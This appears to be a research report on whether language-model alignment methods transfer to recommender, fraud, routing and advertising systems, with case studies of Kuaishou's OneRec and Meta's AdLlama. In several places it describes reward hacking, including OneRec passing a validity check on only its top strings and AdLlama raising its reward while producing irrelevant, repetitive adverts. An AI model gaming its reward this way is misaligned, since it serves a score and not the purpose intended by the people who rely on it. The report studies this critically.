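# Whether alignment techniques built for general AI models transfer to recommender, fraud, routing and advertising systems

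## Narrow optimisers, general models and what transfer would mean

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Most of its working methods were developed for large language models, the text-producing systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Much of the machine learning that companies and governments run has other uses, such as ordering the posts in a feed, flagging payments that look fraudulent, picking a driving route or deciding which advert a person sees. In this report, a narrow optimiser is a system of this kind, which chooses among a fixed kind of action (which post, which route, which case to flag) to raise a measured score. A general model is a large language model that learned from broad data and serves many tasks.

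The two kinds of system fail in a similar way, which is why a method might be expected to carry over from one to the other. Each learns to improve a proxy, a number that stands in for what somebody wanted, until a better number no longer means a better result. Recommenders use clicks as a proxy for interest, and general models use a rater's approval as a proxy for a good answer.

### How a narrow optimiser works

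Recommenders, which select and order items such as posts, videos or products for each user, are the best documented kind. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey by Jonathan Stray, Alon Halevy and twenty co-authors, some of whom work on large commercial recommenders, sets out a simplified design that many real systems share. Moderators and their software first remove items that break the platform's rules. A fast, crude step then cuts the remaining pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates for this user at this moment. A ranking model takes each candidate and predicts how the user would respond: the probability of a click, a like, a reply, a share. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results, often with other signals such as the credibility of the source:

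score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

It sorts the items by that total and finally compares the top ones with each other so that one author or topic does not fill the screen. Meta's public description, *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, gives much the same sequence.

Most of the predicted responses are forms of engagement, which the survey defines as behaviour that users produce in normal use of a platform and that people think correlates with value to somebody. The platform logs what the user does next, and engineers train the next version of the model on that log. The model therefore learns from reactions to the posts that earlier versions showed, and learns very little about the posts they did not show.

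X, formerly Twitter, has made the weights unusually easy to inspect. It published the working values for its "For You" feed on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the code, counts about sixty predicted actions for every post. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and reporting the post −234.

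Take two posts from accounts that a reader follows, with invented probabilities and only two of the sixty terms. For a holiday photo the model predicts a like with probability 0.20 and a reply with probability 0.01. For a provocative question about politics the figures are 0.06 and 0.03. The August weights give:

photo: 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15

question: 0.5 × 0.06 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.18

The question ranks first. If an engineer lowers the reply weight from 5 to 2, the photo scores 0.12 and the question 0.09, so the order reverses even though the reader, the posts and the predictions have not changed. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 3.5. A rule applied after the sum can also reverse the order. X multiplies the score of posts from accounts the reader does not follow by 0.75, so at the original weights the same question from such an account would score 0.135 and rank below the photo.

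The report weight in the August code multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will report the post, and reports are so rare that the weight has to be large to matter at all. As the blogger points out, readers of the code misread this formula when they claimed that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). The weights also change. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed after an earlier code release that platforms adjust their weights often. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread that follows each release, X's like weight was 0.708 by late autumn 2026, and the weight on a predicted "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72.

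Advertising, fraud and routing systems follow the same template. An advertising system typically combines the predicted probability of a click with the advertiser's bid. A fraud system scores each payment or benefit claim for suspicion, and the number of cases investigators can open limits how many it flags. A route planner predicts travel times along alternative paths. In each system, some of the behaviour comes from data and some from numbers that a person entered, and disputes about values often become disputes about those numbers.

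### The question as recommender researchers first put it

In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) collected cases in which large platforms had changed their recommenders to serve goals other than relevance, and asked what alignment research could add. In their clearest case, clickbait, early recommenders ranked items by the chance of a click, which rewarded lurid headlines. Companies including Yahoo and Facebook responded by using dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before coming back. Hand-designed measures like this missed a lot, so Facebook, Flipboard and others had people label examples of clickbait and trained classifiers on the labels.

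Stray and colleagues found that most such efforts follow the same routine. Designers notice and name a problem, build a labelled dataset and a classifier for it, and adjust the recommender to produce more or less of what the classifier detects. The adjustment can be an extra objective in training, a preference among managers for launching changes that improve the new metric, or the demotion of items as they are served. Each value needs its own classifier. Stray and colleagues granted that this approach had worked on a variety of issues, but criticised it as reactive, slow (taking months or years per problem) and biased towards the problems designers happen to see. It can also replace one problem with another. For example, a platform that switches from optimising for clicks to optimising for time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

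They took four directions from alignment research. The first was better measures of what matters, such as the well-being surveys that governments already use. The second was participation by the people affected, as in a volunteer food-delivery service whose drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of their own preferences. The models then voted on how to match deliveries. The third was learning values through continuing interaction instead of from a frozen dataset, with tools such as inverse reward design, which treats the objective a designer wrote down as evidence about the intended one. The fourth was relying on users' considered judgments, for instance by showing them a summary of their past month on the platform and asking whether they are happy with it.

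The paper borrowed mostly aims. Of the four, only interactive learning came with algorithms, and the authors ran no experiments with any of them. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) does report an experiment, though in a toy world. Simulated users played a game in which they could cooperate or cheat, and a recommender suggested new contacts to anyone who was unhappy with a current one. A recommender that always suggested cheats got the most use, because contented cooperators stop asking for new contacts. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement generally, but not always, left the simulated society worse off. The result illustrates a mechanism but does not measure how large the effect would be on a real platform.

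Stray has since helped build a feed that applies one of the 2021 ideas. In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, DiResta and Kramer (2026) introduce MySky, which runs on the social network Bluesky and has more than 60,000 daily users. It keeps the usual pipeline of sources, ranking and diversification but lets readers adjust the settings, with sliders for how "engaging" and how "constructive" the posts should be.

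### Four techniques from general models

In 2021 alignment research had few finished methods to lend. The best known arrived with chat models, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, came first. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls it the de facto standard for aligning these models with human preferences. Developers begin with a model that has already learned from example answers. People then compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and each such preference pair becomes a training example for a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The Bradley–Terry formula ties the scores to the choices:

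P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters. Training moves the scores until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

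r(answer) − β · log( π(answer) / π₀(answer) )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β sets how strongly drift from the starting model is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those that people compared. Very different answers can score highly for no good reason, and a model that learns to produce them is reward hacking, which means raising its reward without serving the intended purpose. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

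*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) recounts how OpenAI's InstructGPT popularised RLHF and was followed by ChatGPT and GPT-4. One criticism in the current literature is that a single score handles conflicting values badly. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) points to work that keeps several objectives separate and adjusts their weights to suit the setting. Recommenders already work in roughly this way, with separate predictions and editable weights, so chat developers are catching up with them on this point.

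A constitution is a written statement of principles for training a model or judging its outputs. The leading example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, whose principles include avoiding harm and preserving honesty. In the original method, the model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, and developers train on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers under the principles, and these comparisons replace human ratings in the reward-model step. People can read, debate and amend a constitution, which they cannot do with the inside of a reward model. Developers still have to test how the model interprets a phrase like "avoid harm".

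Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's outputs from its internal workings. A network processes an input by computing long lists of numbers, called activations. A single number seldom matches a single idea, so researchers look for patterns that do. They may train a simple classifier on the activations, or a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activations as a few active features, which people then try to name. A name is only a hypothesis until someone turns the feature up or off and checks whether the output changes as the name implies. This work matters for safety because a model might pass every behavioural test for the wrong reasons, and examining its internals could reveal that.

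An evaluation tests a model's behaviour before or during deployment. Testers ask the model fixed questions and grade its answers, try to provoke outputs that the developer has forbidden, or place the model in a simulated workplace with tools and record what it does. Developers use the results to decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions. Evaluations are limited because they cover only the situations that testers thought to include.

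### Where the two kinds of system differ

A recommender picks from a finite list. The 2024 version of *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, by Stray, Halevy and colleagues, puts the list at hundreds to millions of items depending on the task, far fewer than the paragraphs a chat model could write. The operator can therefore remove bad options before the optimiser chooses among them, which chat developers cannot do. But this advantage applies only to single items. The survey gives the example of a diet video, which may be fine by itself, while an endless stream of them may harm someone with an eating disorder.

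Of the alignment techniques, constitutions depend most on a model's ability to process text. A fraud scorer that takes in amounts, dates and account ages cannot process a sentence about honesty. Some recommenders are now built more like language models. X describes its ranking model as a transformer based on Grok, its language model, and the Chinese video platform Kuaishou has a generative recommender. But sharing an architecture with a language model does not by itself enable a network that outputs probabilities of likes and replies to follow instructions.

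Narrow optimisers appear to have plenty of feedback. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* says that behavioural data is many orders of magnitude more plentiful than anything surveys or paid annotation can supply, but warns that behaviour reflects habit, missing information and lowered expectations as well as preference. Some platforms try to combine the advantages of behavioural data and surveys. Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were worth their time, YouTube runs satisfaction surveys, and a common industry method trains a model on a small number of such answers to predict what every other user would have said. Recommender engineers were using this method before ChatGPT existed, and the model it trains is effectively a reward model, because it learns from a few explicit judgments and an optimiser uses its output.

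The true outcome often becomes known late. A rater can judge a chat answer in minutes, but Stray, Halevy and colleagues say users may take three to six months to adapt fully to a change in a recommender, and most deployed recommenders predict only the immediate response. Reinforcement learning could in principle plan over longer periods, but developers usually have to train it on logs from an older system, whose users were reacting to different recommendations. A bank may learn of a fraudulent payment only when the customer disputes it weeks later, and it may never learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. Statisticians call it the selective labels problem when the true outcome is known only for cases in which somebody made a particular decision.

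When a chat assistant gives a bad answer, much of the harm usually falls on the person using it. Narrow optimisers can also harm people who don't use them. Stray and colleagues mention driving directions that bring congestion to calm neighbourhoods, whose residents may never have opened the app. In fraud detection, the user is an investigator or a bank, but a false alarm harms the person whose claim or payment the system scored. A method that learns from users' feedback has no data from these people.

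### Three tests for a claim of transfer

Saying that an alignment technique works for recommenders can mean several things, and the technique may transfer in one sense but not in another. It transfers procedurally if engineers can run the same training steps on the narrow system. This is often possible. A preference pair, for example, needs only two outputs and a record of which did better, so two adverts with their click counts are enough. Procedural transfer is therefore the easiest test to pass and, by itself, the least informative.

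The test of aim is whether the procedure still serves its original purpose. If clicks replace human judgments, the Bradley–Terry arithmetic is unchanged, but r now predicts clicks. Whether that counts as alignment depends on what "alignment" means, and people use the word in conflicting senses. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three. In the sense of task reliability, a system is aligned if it does what its developers want. In the sense of social judiciousness, it is misaligned if its use creates or worsens undesirable trends in society. Takeover avoidance concerns future systems that might pursue goals of their own against human interests. The paper illustrates a conflict between the first two with a recommender that maximises clicks as its designers intended, but feeds addiction or polarisation in doing so. Such a system succeeds at task reliability and fails at social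 judiciousness.

So a technique that makes a narrow optimiser better at its assigned score has transferred in one sense of alignment but may have done harm in another. Jha and colleagues go further and call the ideals competing technical priorities. Their main example is that work to reduce a language model's false statements could also make a future hostile model better at deceiving its overseers. They consider the objection that the ideals mostly agree in practice, and accept it for some projects, such as filtering training data. Their argument is conceptual, and they leave it to later experiments to measure how often the conflicts arise. The argument is useful for recommenders almost regardless of those measurements, because it means anyone who reports success has to say what they aligned and to whose wishes.

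The test of evidence is whether the findings that justify trust in one system also justify trust in the other. Chat evaluations score single conversations, but a feed or a fraud model may do harm through the combined effect of thousands of choices that each look reasonable. Narrow systems have a kind of evidence that chat developers' pre-release tests lack, the A/B test, in which the operator randomly assigns real users to two versions and compares what happens. Operators often add guardrails, which are limits on how far other chosen measures may fall. Random assignment gives good grounds for saying that the new version caused the difference, but a three-week test can't show effects that take six months to appear, or effects on quantities that nobody recorded. Routing is harder to test because both groups of drivers share the same roads, so a change for one group alters the other's journeys,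 and the people who live along those roads are in neither group.

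## Kuaishou's video recommender: post-training borrowed from chat models

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has published an unusually detailed record of using methods from chat models to train OneRec, which recommends videos on its apps. OneRec's developers reported using DPO in February 2025, reinforcement learning with a reward model in June, and rewards computed directly from viewers' behavior in August. The training steps carried over with some fixes. But the aim changed, because no person compared two recommendations and chose the better one at any stage.

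### Videos as short strings of codes

Training an ordinary recommender makes its separate predictions more accurate but never adjusts the model to raise their weighted total, so no step corresponds to RLHF. *The Case for RL-Aligned Ranking in RecSys*, an opinion piece in the practitioners' newsletter RecsysML + LLMs, treats this missing step as the main thing recommender engineers have yet to copy from language models. DPO and reinforcement learning both work by raising or lowering the probability of a whole output, and a model that predicts clicks and likes separately doesn't directly provide that probability.

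*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the older approach, which scores the match between a user and every candidate, with generative models, which produce the recommended item directly. To recommend a video the way a language model produces a sentence, a model needs to represent each video as a sequence of codes. Kuaishou's engineers turned each video's caption, speech, on-screen text, cover and sampled frames into lists of numbers, and adjusted them so that videos with similar audiences have similar numbers. A clustering algorithm sorts all the videos into 8,192 groups, and each video's group number becomes its first code. The algorithm then subtracts the group's centre from each video's numbers, clusters what remains to get a second code, and repeats the step for a third, so the later codes refine the rough grouping given by the first.

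Given a user's viewing history, the model predicts the codes one after another:

π(video | user) = P(c₁ | user) · P(c₂ | user, c₁) · P(c₃ | user, c₁, c₂)

If the three codes have probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.90, the video's probability is their product, 0.018. Post-training can now raise or lower that probability, as it would for a chatbot's three-word answer. But three codes allow about 550 billion combinations and the platform has only billions of videos, so most combinations don't correspond to any video, which later caused problems.

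### February 2025: preference pairs without people

In *OneRec*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) first trained the model to imitate good sessions from the logs. A session is the short list of videos that the app returns for one request. Their criteria for a good session included at least five videos watched, a long total viewing time, and likes or shares. They then wanted to apply DPO, but they lacked the direct comparisons that chat developers can collect. A rater can read two answers to the same prompt, but a viewer gets only one list per request, so nobody finds out how she would have reacted to another.

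So they trained a reward model on the logs to predict watch time, views, follows and likes for any session, and used its scores in place of human judges. For a random 1% of training samples, the current model generated 128 candidate sessions. The highest-scoring session became the winner of a preference pair and the lowest-scoring one the loser. DPO then minimises

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( M′(win) / M(win) ) − log( M′(lose) / M(lose) ) ] )

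where M is the model before this round, M′ is the model in training, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Before any change the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the bracket rises to 1.39 and, with β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22. The improved model generates the next round's candidates.

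In a live test on 1% of Kuaishou's main traffic, the model raised total watch time over the existing system by 1.21% without preference pairs and by 1.68% with them. Deng and colleagues calculated the offline results with the pretrained reward model, and those gains looked much larger, with the highest predicted chance of a like among the generated sessions rising from 0.066 to 0.120. However, a high score from a reward model is weak evidence once training has selected for that score. They reported that the system had "limitations" on likes with real users but gave no live like counts, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the offline gain was illusory.

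### June 2025: reinforcement learning on a learned score

*OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes Kuaishou's switch to reinforcement learning. The reward model predicts each kind of behaviour separately, and a final layer combines its internal results with information about the user to produce a single number, the P-Score. An ordinary recommender adds up its predictions with fixed weights, whereas this combination can differ from user to user. Engineers still choose how much each behaviour counts in training the reward model.

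For each user in a 1% sample, the model generates 512 videos and the reward model scores them. Each video's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of videos with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. The method is a modified form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which language-model developers use widely. The team dropped the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model because they found that training on viewing logs at the same time kept the model stable.

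Reinforcement learning made the model worse at generating valid video identifiers, and more than half of the strings it produced no longer named a real video. The team added a format reward for valid strings. When they checked only the five most probable strings out of 128, those five soon reached 100% validity, but validity across the whole set rose and then fell. This was reward hacking on a very small scale, because the model learned to pass the check without learning to generate valid strings reliably. Checking five strings at random instead raised validity across the set to 95%.

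The team itself used the term "reward hacking" for a different result. In a series of experiments, they based the reward only on the predicted chance that the user would view the video. Letting the current model, rather than a frozen copy, generate the training candidates raised that reward by 5.61%. Among real users, the gain over the old system in app stay time, the total time people spend in the app, rose only from 1.51% to 1.56%. The team attributed this to a poor definition of the reward, "leading to slight reward hacking".

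The main live test only partly supports the claim that post-training made the system better. On the Kuaishou app and its sister app Kuaishou Lite, the generator with reinforcement learning roughly matched the old pipeline on stay time (+0.01% and +0.06%), and likes fell by 2.00% and 2.64%. The advertised stay-time gains of 0.54% and 1.24% came when the reward model also picked among the generator's outputs before users saw them. In a separate comparison, training on the P-Score added 0.26% and 0.22%. Kuaishou counts a change of 0.1% as statistically significant, so these gains are real, but much of the reward model's value came from filtering finished recommendations, which recommenders did long before RLHF.

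One part of the reward had a purpose other than engagement. Without it, OneRec showed many more videos from content farms, accounts that clip and repost other people's material. When such videos exceeded a chosen share, the team multiplied their reward by a factor below one. Exposure to them fell by 9.59% and watch time held steady. An engineer who can identify any other unwanted kind of video can reduce it the same way during training, instead of adding another filter at the end. But the company set the share using its own judgment about its platform, and viewers had no part in the decision. The team listed the reward design among the system's limitations and described it as "still very rudimentary".

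### August 2025: rewards from what viewers did

By the time of *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), OneRec was handling a quarter of all requests, so the team had plenty of real reactions to its recommendations. They wanted to stop depending on the reward model. Scoring generated videos took so much compute that they had sampled only 1% of users, and a generator might learn to exploit the reward model's errors. They chose playing time as the new signal because it is available for every view and closely tracks time spent in the app.

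Raw seconds favour long videos. The team therefore put each user's past videos into buckets by length, with the buckets widening exponentially, and compared a new view only with that user's earlier views in the same bucket:

q = (earlier views in the bucket that lasted no longer than this one) / (all earlier views in the bucket)

Suppose one bucket holds videos of 32 to 64 seconds, and a viewer's last eight plays in it ran for 3, 5, 8, 12, 20, 31, 40 and 52 seconds. She now watches 41 seconds of a 45-second clip. Seven of the eight earlier plays were shorter, so q = 7/8 = 0.875. Next she watches 100 seconds of a ten-minute video, which falls in a different bucket. Her last eight plays there ran for 20, 45, 60, 90, 150, 240, 300 and 420 seconds. Four were shorter, so q = 4/8 = 0.5, which is lower than the clip's score even though she watched the ten-minute video for more than twice as long.

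The last step turns q into a reward. In each training batch, the team finds the cut-off for the top quarter of q values. A video gets −1 if the viewer pressed "dislike", however long she watched. Otherwise, it gets +1 if its q is in the top quarter and 0 if not. If the cut-off is 0.80, the clip gets +1 and the ten-minute video gets 0. A video that she abandoned after two seconds also gets 0, as does one that she liked and shared but watched only briefly.

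In the −1 cases, the usual update pushes against a disliked item in proportion to 1/π, where π is the probability the model currently gives it. A code with a probability of 0.001 hardly needs suppressing, yet its multiplier is 1,000. The team's method, gradient-bounded policy optimisation (GBPO), caps the multiplier at 1/(1 − π), which is about 1 in this example. Chat developers clip their updates for similar reasons, but the team found that the usual clipping did not protect against this case.

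### What the live tests measured

The team compared OneRec-V2 with the June version for a week, on apps with 400 million daily users. App stay time rose by 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite. Likes, follows, comments and shares all rose by a few per cent. V2 also had a different network design, so these figures don't show how much the new reward contributed.

A smaller experiment comes closer. It gave the new network three different rewards and compared each version with the June system:

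| Change against the June system | Reward model | Viewer behaviour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou: app stay time | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Kuaishou: likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Kuaishou: comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Kuaishou Lite: app stay time | +0.163% | +0.213% | +0.207% |
| Kuaishou Lite: likes | +7.8% | +4.0% | +6.3% |
| Kuaishou Lite: comments | +11.3% | +4.0% | +7.0% |

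On stay time, the reward from behaviour beat the reward model by 0.03 and 0.05 percentage points, less than the 0.1% that the company treats as significant. The reward model did far better on likes and comments, which the team attributed to its learned score combining many behaviours, whereas the new reward is mostly playing time. The hybrid lost little stay time and kept much of the gain in interactions, but the team used the behaviour reward alone in the main test to keep the system simpler.

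Another experiment kept the reward fixed and changed the source of the training samples. When the team used only views of videos recommended by the old pipeline, stay time rose slightly but comments fell by about 5% on both apps. When they added views of OneRec's own recommendations, keeping the total number of samples roughly the same, comments rose by 6.4% on Kuaishou and 5.1% on Kuaishou Lite. Language-model researchers have likewise found that models improve more from feedback on their own outputs. This is a drawback for a recommender, because the method works best only after the company has deployed the system to a great many people.

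The size of that swing is uncertain, though. According to the team, the behaviour-only version in the table had the same set-up as the version that gained 6.4% in comments on Kuaishou, but it gained only 0.9%. Either comment counts vary a lot between tests or something else changed, and the report gives no margins of error that would settle which.

The most worrying result is in an appendix. In the main test, V2 handled only some of the treated users' requests, but in a separate group with 1% of traffic, it handled every request. In that group, comments rose by 29% on Kuaishou and 17% on Kuaishou Lite, while views of cold-start videos, which are too new to have much of an audience, fell by 44.7% and 36.7%. The team acknowledged this as "a critical challenge". The drop first harms people who post new videos, and a reward that compares a viewer's playing times doesn't account for them.

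### Whether behavioural rewards avoid reward hacking

The V2 team wrote that rewards based on user feedback "can avoid the issue of reward hacking", but elsewhere in the same report they claimed only that such rewards reduce the risk. The difference depends on what "reward hacking" means. Recommender engineers generally use the term for a policy that exploits errors in a learned reward model, so that the predicted score goes up but the live metric doesn't. In that sense, the stronger claim is nearly true by construction. If the reward is playing time that the app recorded, there is no reward model's prediction to exploit, and the system gets no credit for strange outputs that nobody watched.

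The claim fails under the wider meaning, which is raising a measured reward without serving its purpose. A reward model that predicts watch time can go wrong because the prediction is inaccurate or because watch time is a poor guide to what the viewer values. V2 removes only the first source of error. Someone who watches infuriating videos to the end, and wishes she didn't, keeps producing +1s. Comparing her with her own history doesn't help, since the history records the same habit.

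Playing time isn't even a reliable record of attention. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, describes an interface that replays each video until the user scrolls on, so an unattended phone can keep playing. The study also identifies total engagement as the platform's central business metric, because its revenue depends on use of the app. A company in this position has little commercial reason to check whether users benefit from what they watch.

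The best counter-evidence in the V2 report is its measure of how long users keep returning over seven days, which rose by 0.069% on Kuaishou and 0.034% on Kuaishou Lite. People who felt badly served might have left, but habit also brings people back, and a week is short when users can take months to adapt to a new recommender. The team did not directly test satisfaction or well-being. They conceded that their fixed rules only link short-term watching to long-term value, and that the model does not yet optimise long-term value itself.

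### What industrial papers changed in 2026

Much of the 2026 work tries to make the reward more trustworthy or the training more stable. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Yao and Zou (2026) used a production ranking model at the retailer JD.com as the reward. The ranker had learned from logs of what earlier systems chose to show, so its accuracy varied from sample to sample. Its scores helped most when the generator was uncertain and the ranker could tell the item the user chose from the generated alternatives. On other samples the scores had no effect or did harm, so the reward was used selectively in training. *OxygenREC-v2* (2026), which presents a shopping recommender, also describes reward hacking as exploitation of an unreliable scorer. It attributes the problem to pretraining, in which the generator never encounters the behaviour it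 should later promote.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreachable Rewards*, addressed a problem that arises from representing items as strings of codes. Their reward depends on the model reaching the item the user chose. If the model gets the first code wrong in every attempt, all attempts score zero, every advantage is zero, and it learns nothing from that example. This happened in over 70% of training samples. They cut the share to below 20% by revealing the first part of the correct string in hard cases, during training only.

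Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), researchers at Kuaishou and the University of Science and Technology of China, have since compared GBPO with five other reinforcement-learning methods in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*. They ran each method three times on public data from the games store Steam. The other five collapsed in every run and GBPO in none, although their best accuracy before collapse was similar to GBPO's. On Amazon shopping data, the researchers also trained the generator to copy the reward model's ranking without any reinforcement learning. This simpler method matched GBPO, with each ahead on six of twelve measures. That was a single offline run, but it is a reason not to credit reinforcement learning with every gain. The researchers also write that GBPO "does not solve the upstream problem of reward specification".

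Another Kuaishou project makes the reward easier to replace. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, leave the generator as it is and apply the reward while it is choosing codes. They start from the same objective as RLHF, reward minus a penalty for drift, and solve it for each code j:

Q(j) ∝ P(j) · exp( R(j) / β )

Here P is the generator's probability, R the predicted reward, and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose one code has probability 0.6 and reward 0, and another has probability 0.3 and reward 1. At β = 1 the second scores higher, 0.82 to 0.60. At β = 2 it scores lower, 0.49 to 0.60. The company can change its priorities without retraining the generator, and in principle could switch to a reward that viewers helped choose. The rewards that Yang and colleagues discuss are clicks, watch time, virtual gifts and other signals of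 business value.

Some of the new objectives do go beyond engagement. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) gives watch time, sharing and cold-start (new) videos each their own part of the generator, with fixed quotas. In a week-long test on Kwai, Kuaishou's app in Brazil, usage time rose by 0.37% and the cold-start measure by 2.09%, so a company can protect new videos without losing viewing time. The baseline for *OxygenREC-v2* included a reward for diversity. Other papers focus on money rather than attention. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) evaluates a recommender on the 1688 marketplace mainly by sales value, which rose by 3.4% over the previous generative system, and also reports more exposure for rarely seen items. Kuaishou's *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), on a reasoning model for local services, reports gains in revenue and impressions. In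 *ReAlign* (Yan and Li, 2026), a re-ranking method from the finance company Intuit Credit Karma, the reward adds up several kinds of engagement using weights that staff set by hand, much as older recommenders do.

Some of these papers also use the word "satisfaction", but their reward formulas may not measure it. *SaFRO* (2026), for short-video search, gives a results page no reward if the user rewrites the query, and otherwise a reward that depends on whether the user comes back. A rewritten query is a better signal of failure than a missing click, but SaFRO is still inferring satisfaction from behaviour. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) asks users instead, which would restore the stated human judgment that RLHF relies on and OneRec left out. However, answers are scarce, and the people who respond may differ from those who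 don't. The usual remedy is a model that predicts everyone else's answers, which would bring back the prediction errors that OneRec-V2 was designed to remove.

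## Meta's ad writer: clicks in place of human preference judgments

Meta's product already writes text, so Meta had less to adapt than Kuaishou, which had to turn its videos into strings of codes before it could use methods from chat models. When an advertiser creates an advert on Facebook, a feature called Text Generation suggests rewordings of what she typed. She can edit the suggestions, ignore them, or run up to five versions at once, and Meta's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained AdLlama, a new model for this feature. Meta followed the RLHF recipe but replaced people's judgments with clicks, and called the method reinforcement learning with performance feedback.

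### From click counts to a reward model

AdLlama and the model it replaced were both built from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat. The older model learned to imitate rewritten adverts, some from a larger language model and some from contractors following instructions such as "make actionable". Its training examples did not include data on which rewrites people clicked.

Many advertisers had already tested several hand-written texts for one advert while keeping the image, title and targeting the same. Jiang and colleagues paired these texts and marked as preferred the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times Facebook showed the advert). They used only English texts that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times, which gave them about 7 million pairs. Keeping everything but the text constant matters because a restaurant and an estate agent attract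 very different numbers of clicks, whatever the wording.

Meta fitted a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, as developers of chat models do. A model that predicted each text's click-through rate directly was worse at ordering similar texts. The reward model they chose picked the better text in about 57% of pairs it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of those errors probably come from the labels. Suppose two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, and Facebook shows each 2,000 times. They would get 62 and 66 clicks on average, so the worse text will get more clicks by chance about a third of the time. The delivery system also gives more impressions to texts that are doing well, so the two texts in a pair may not have reached similar people.

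Jiang and colleagues argue that thousands of people in effect rate each advert, which makes the label less noisy than one annotator's opinion. This is a fair point, but a click is a different kind of evidence from an opinion. A Facebook user, like a Kuaishou viewer, usually sees only one version, and her click shows only that it made her want to look further.

### What each term in the objective prevents

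In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀) − α · length(y)

Here x is the advertiser's text, y is the rewrite and r is the reward model's score. KL, the average of the log ratio in the RLHF formula, measures drift from the starting model. Length is the number of tokens, the word fragments the model processes.

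The first term rewards text that should attract clicks. The second, as in RLHF, penalises drift into unusual text. Jiang and colleagues added the third, a length penalty, because the model tended to write adverts that were too long. With invented values of β = 0.1 and α = 0.01, a 40-token rewrite with a score of 1.5 and a drift of 2 gets 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.9. An 80-token rewrite with a score of 1.9 and a drift of 5 gets 1.9 − 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.6, so training favours the shorter one.

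The penalties did not fully work. After a certain number of training steps, the reward kept rising while the adverts became irrelevant or repetitive, which the team identified as reward hacking. They therefore used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human preference labels to help choose which saved version of the model to use. Human comparisons of outputs were used only for this choice.

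None of the three terms depends on whether the advert is true. A false claim that attracts clicks raises r, and it doesn't have to be long or unusual.

### The 2024 trial

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned AdLlama or the imitation model to 34,849 US advertisers, who created about 640,000 ad variations. After adjustment for the advertisers' histories and other characteristics, the click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), a rise from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the trial is reasonable evidence of an improvement but leaves its size very uncertain. The unadjusted rates were 3.04% with the imitation model and 3.44% with AdLlama.

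Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations (19.9 each, compared with 16.8), but not more adverts. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations also gave the delivery system more versions to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may have come from better selection rather than better writing.

In a footnote, the team calls the click-through rate a proxy for the true goal, purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. Elsewhere they describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they report no data on purchases.

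They also report no measure of truthfulness, complaints or effects on the people who saw the adverts. Their section on limitations mentions creativity, tone and the variety of adverts on the platform, but not accuracy. They had some reason to check accuracy, because they say the machine-written examples used to train the imitation models had "higher hallucination rates" than the human-written ones. The main safeguard they describe is that the advertiser has to select each text before it runs. Advertisers know their products, but they also stand to gain from exaggerating the merits.

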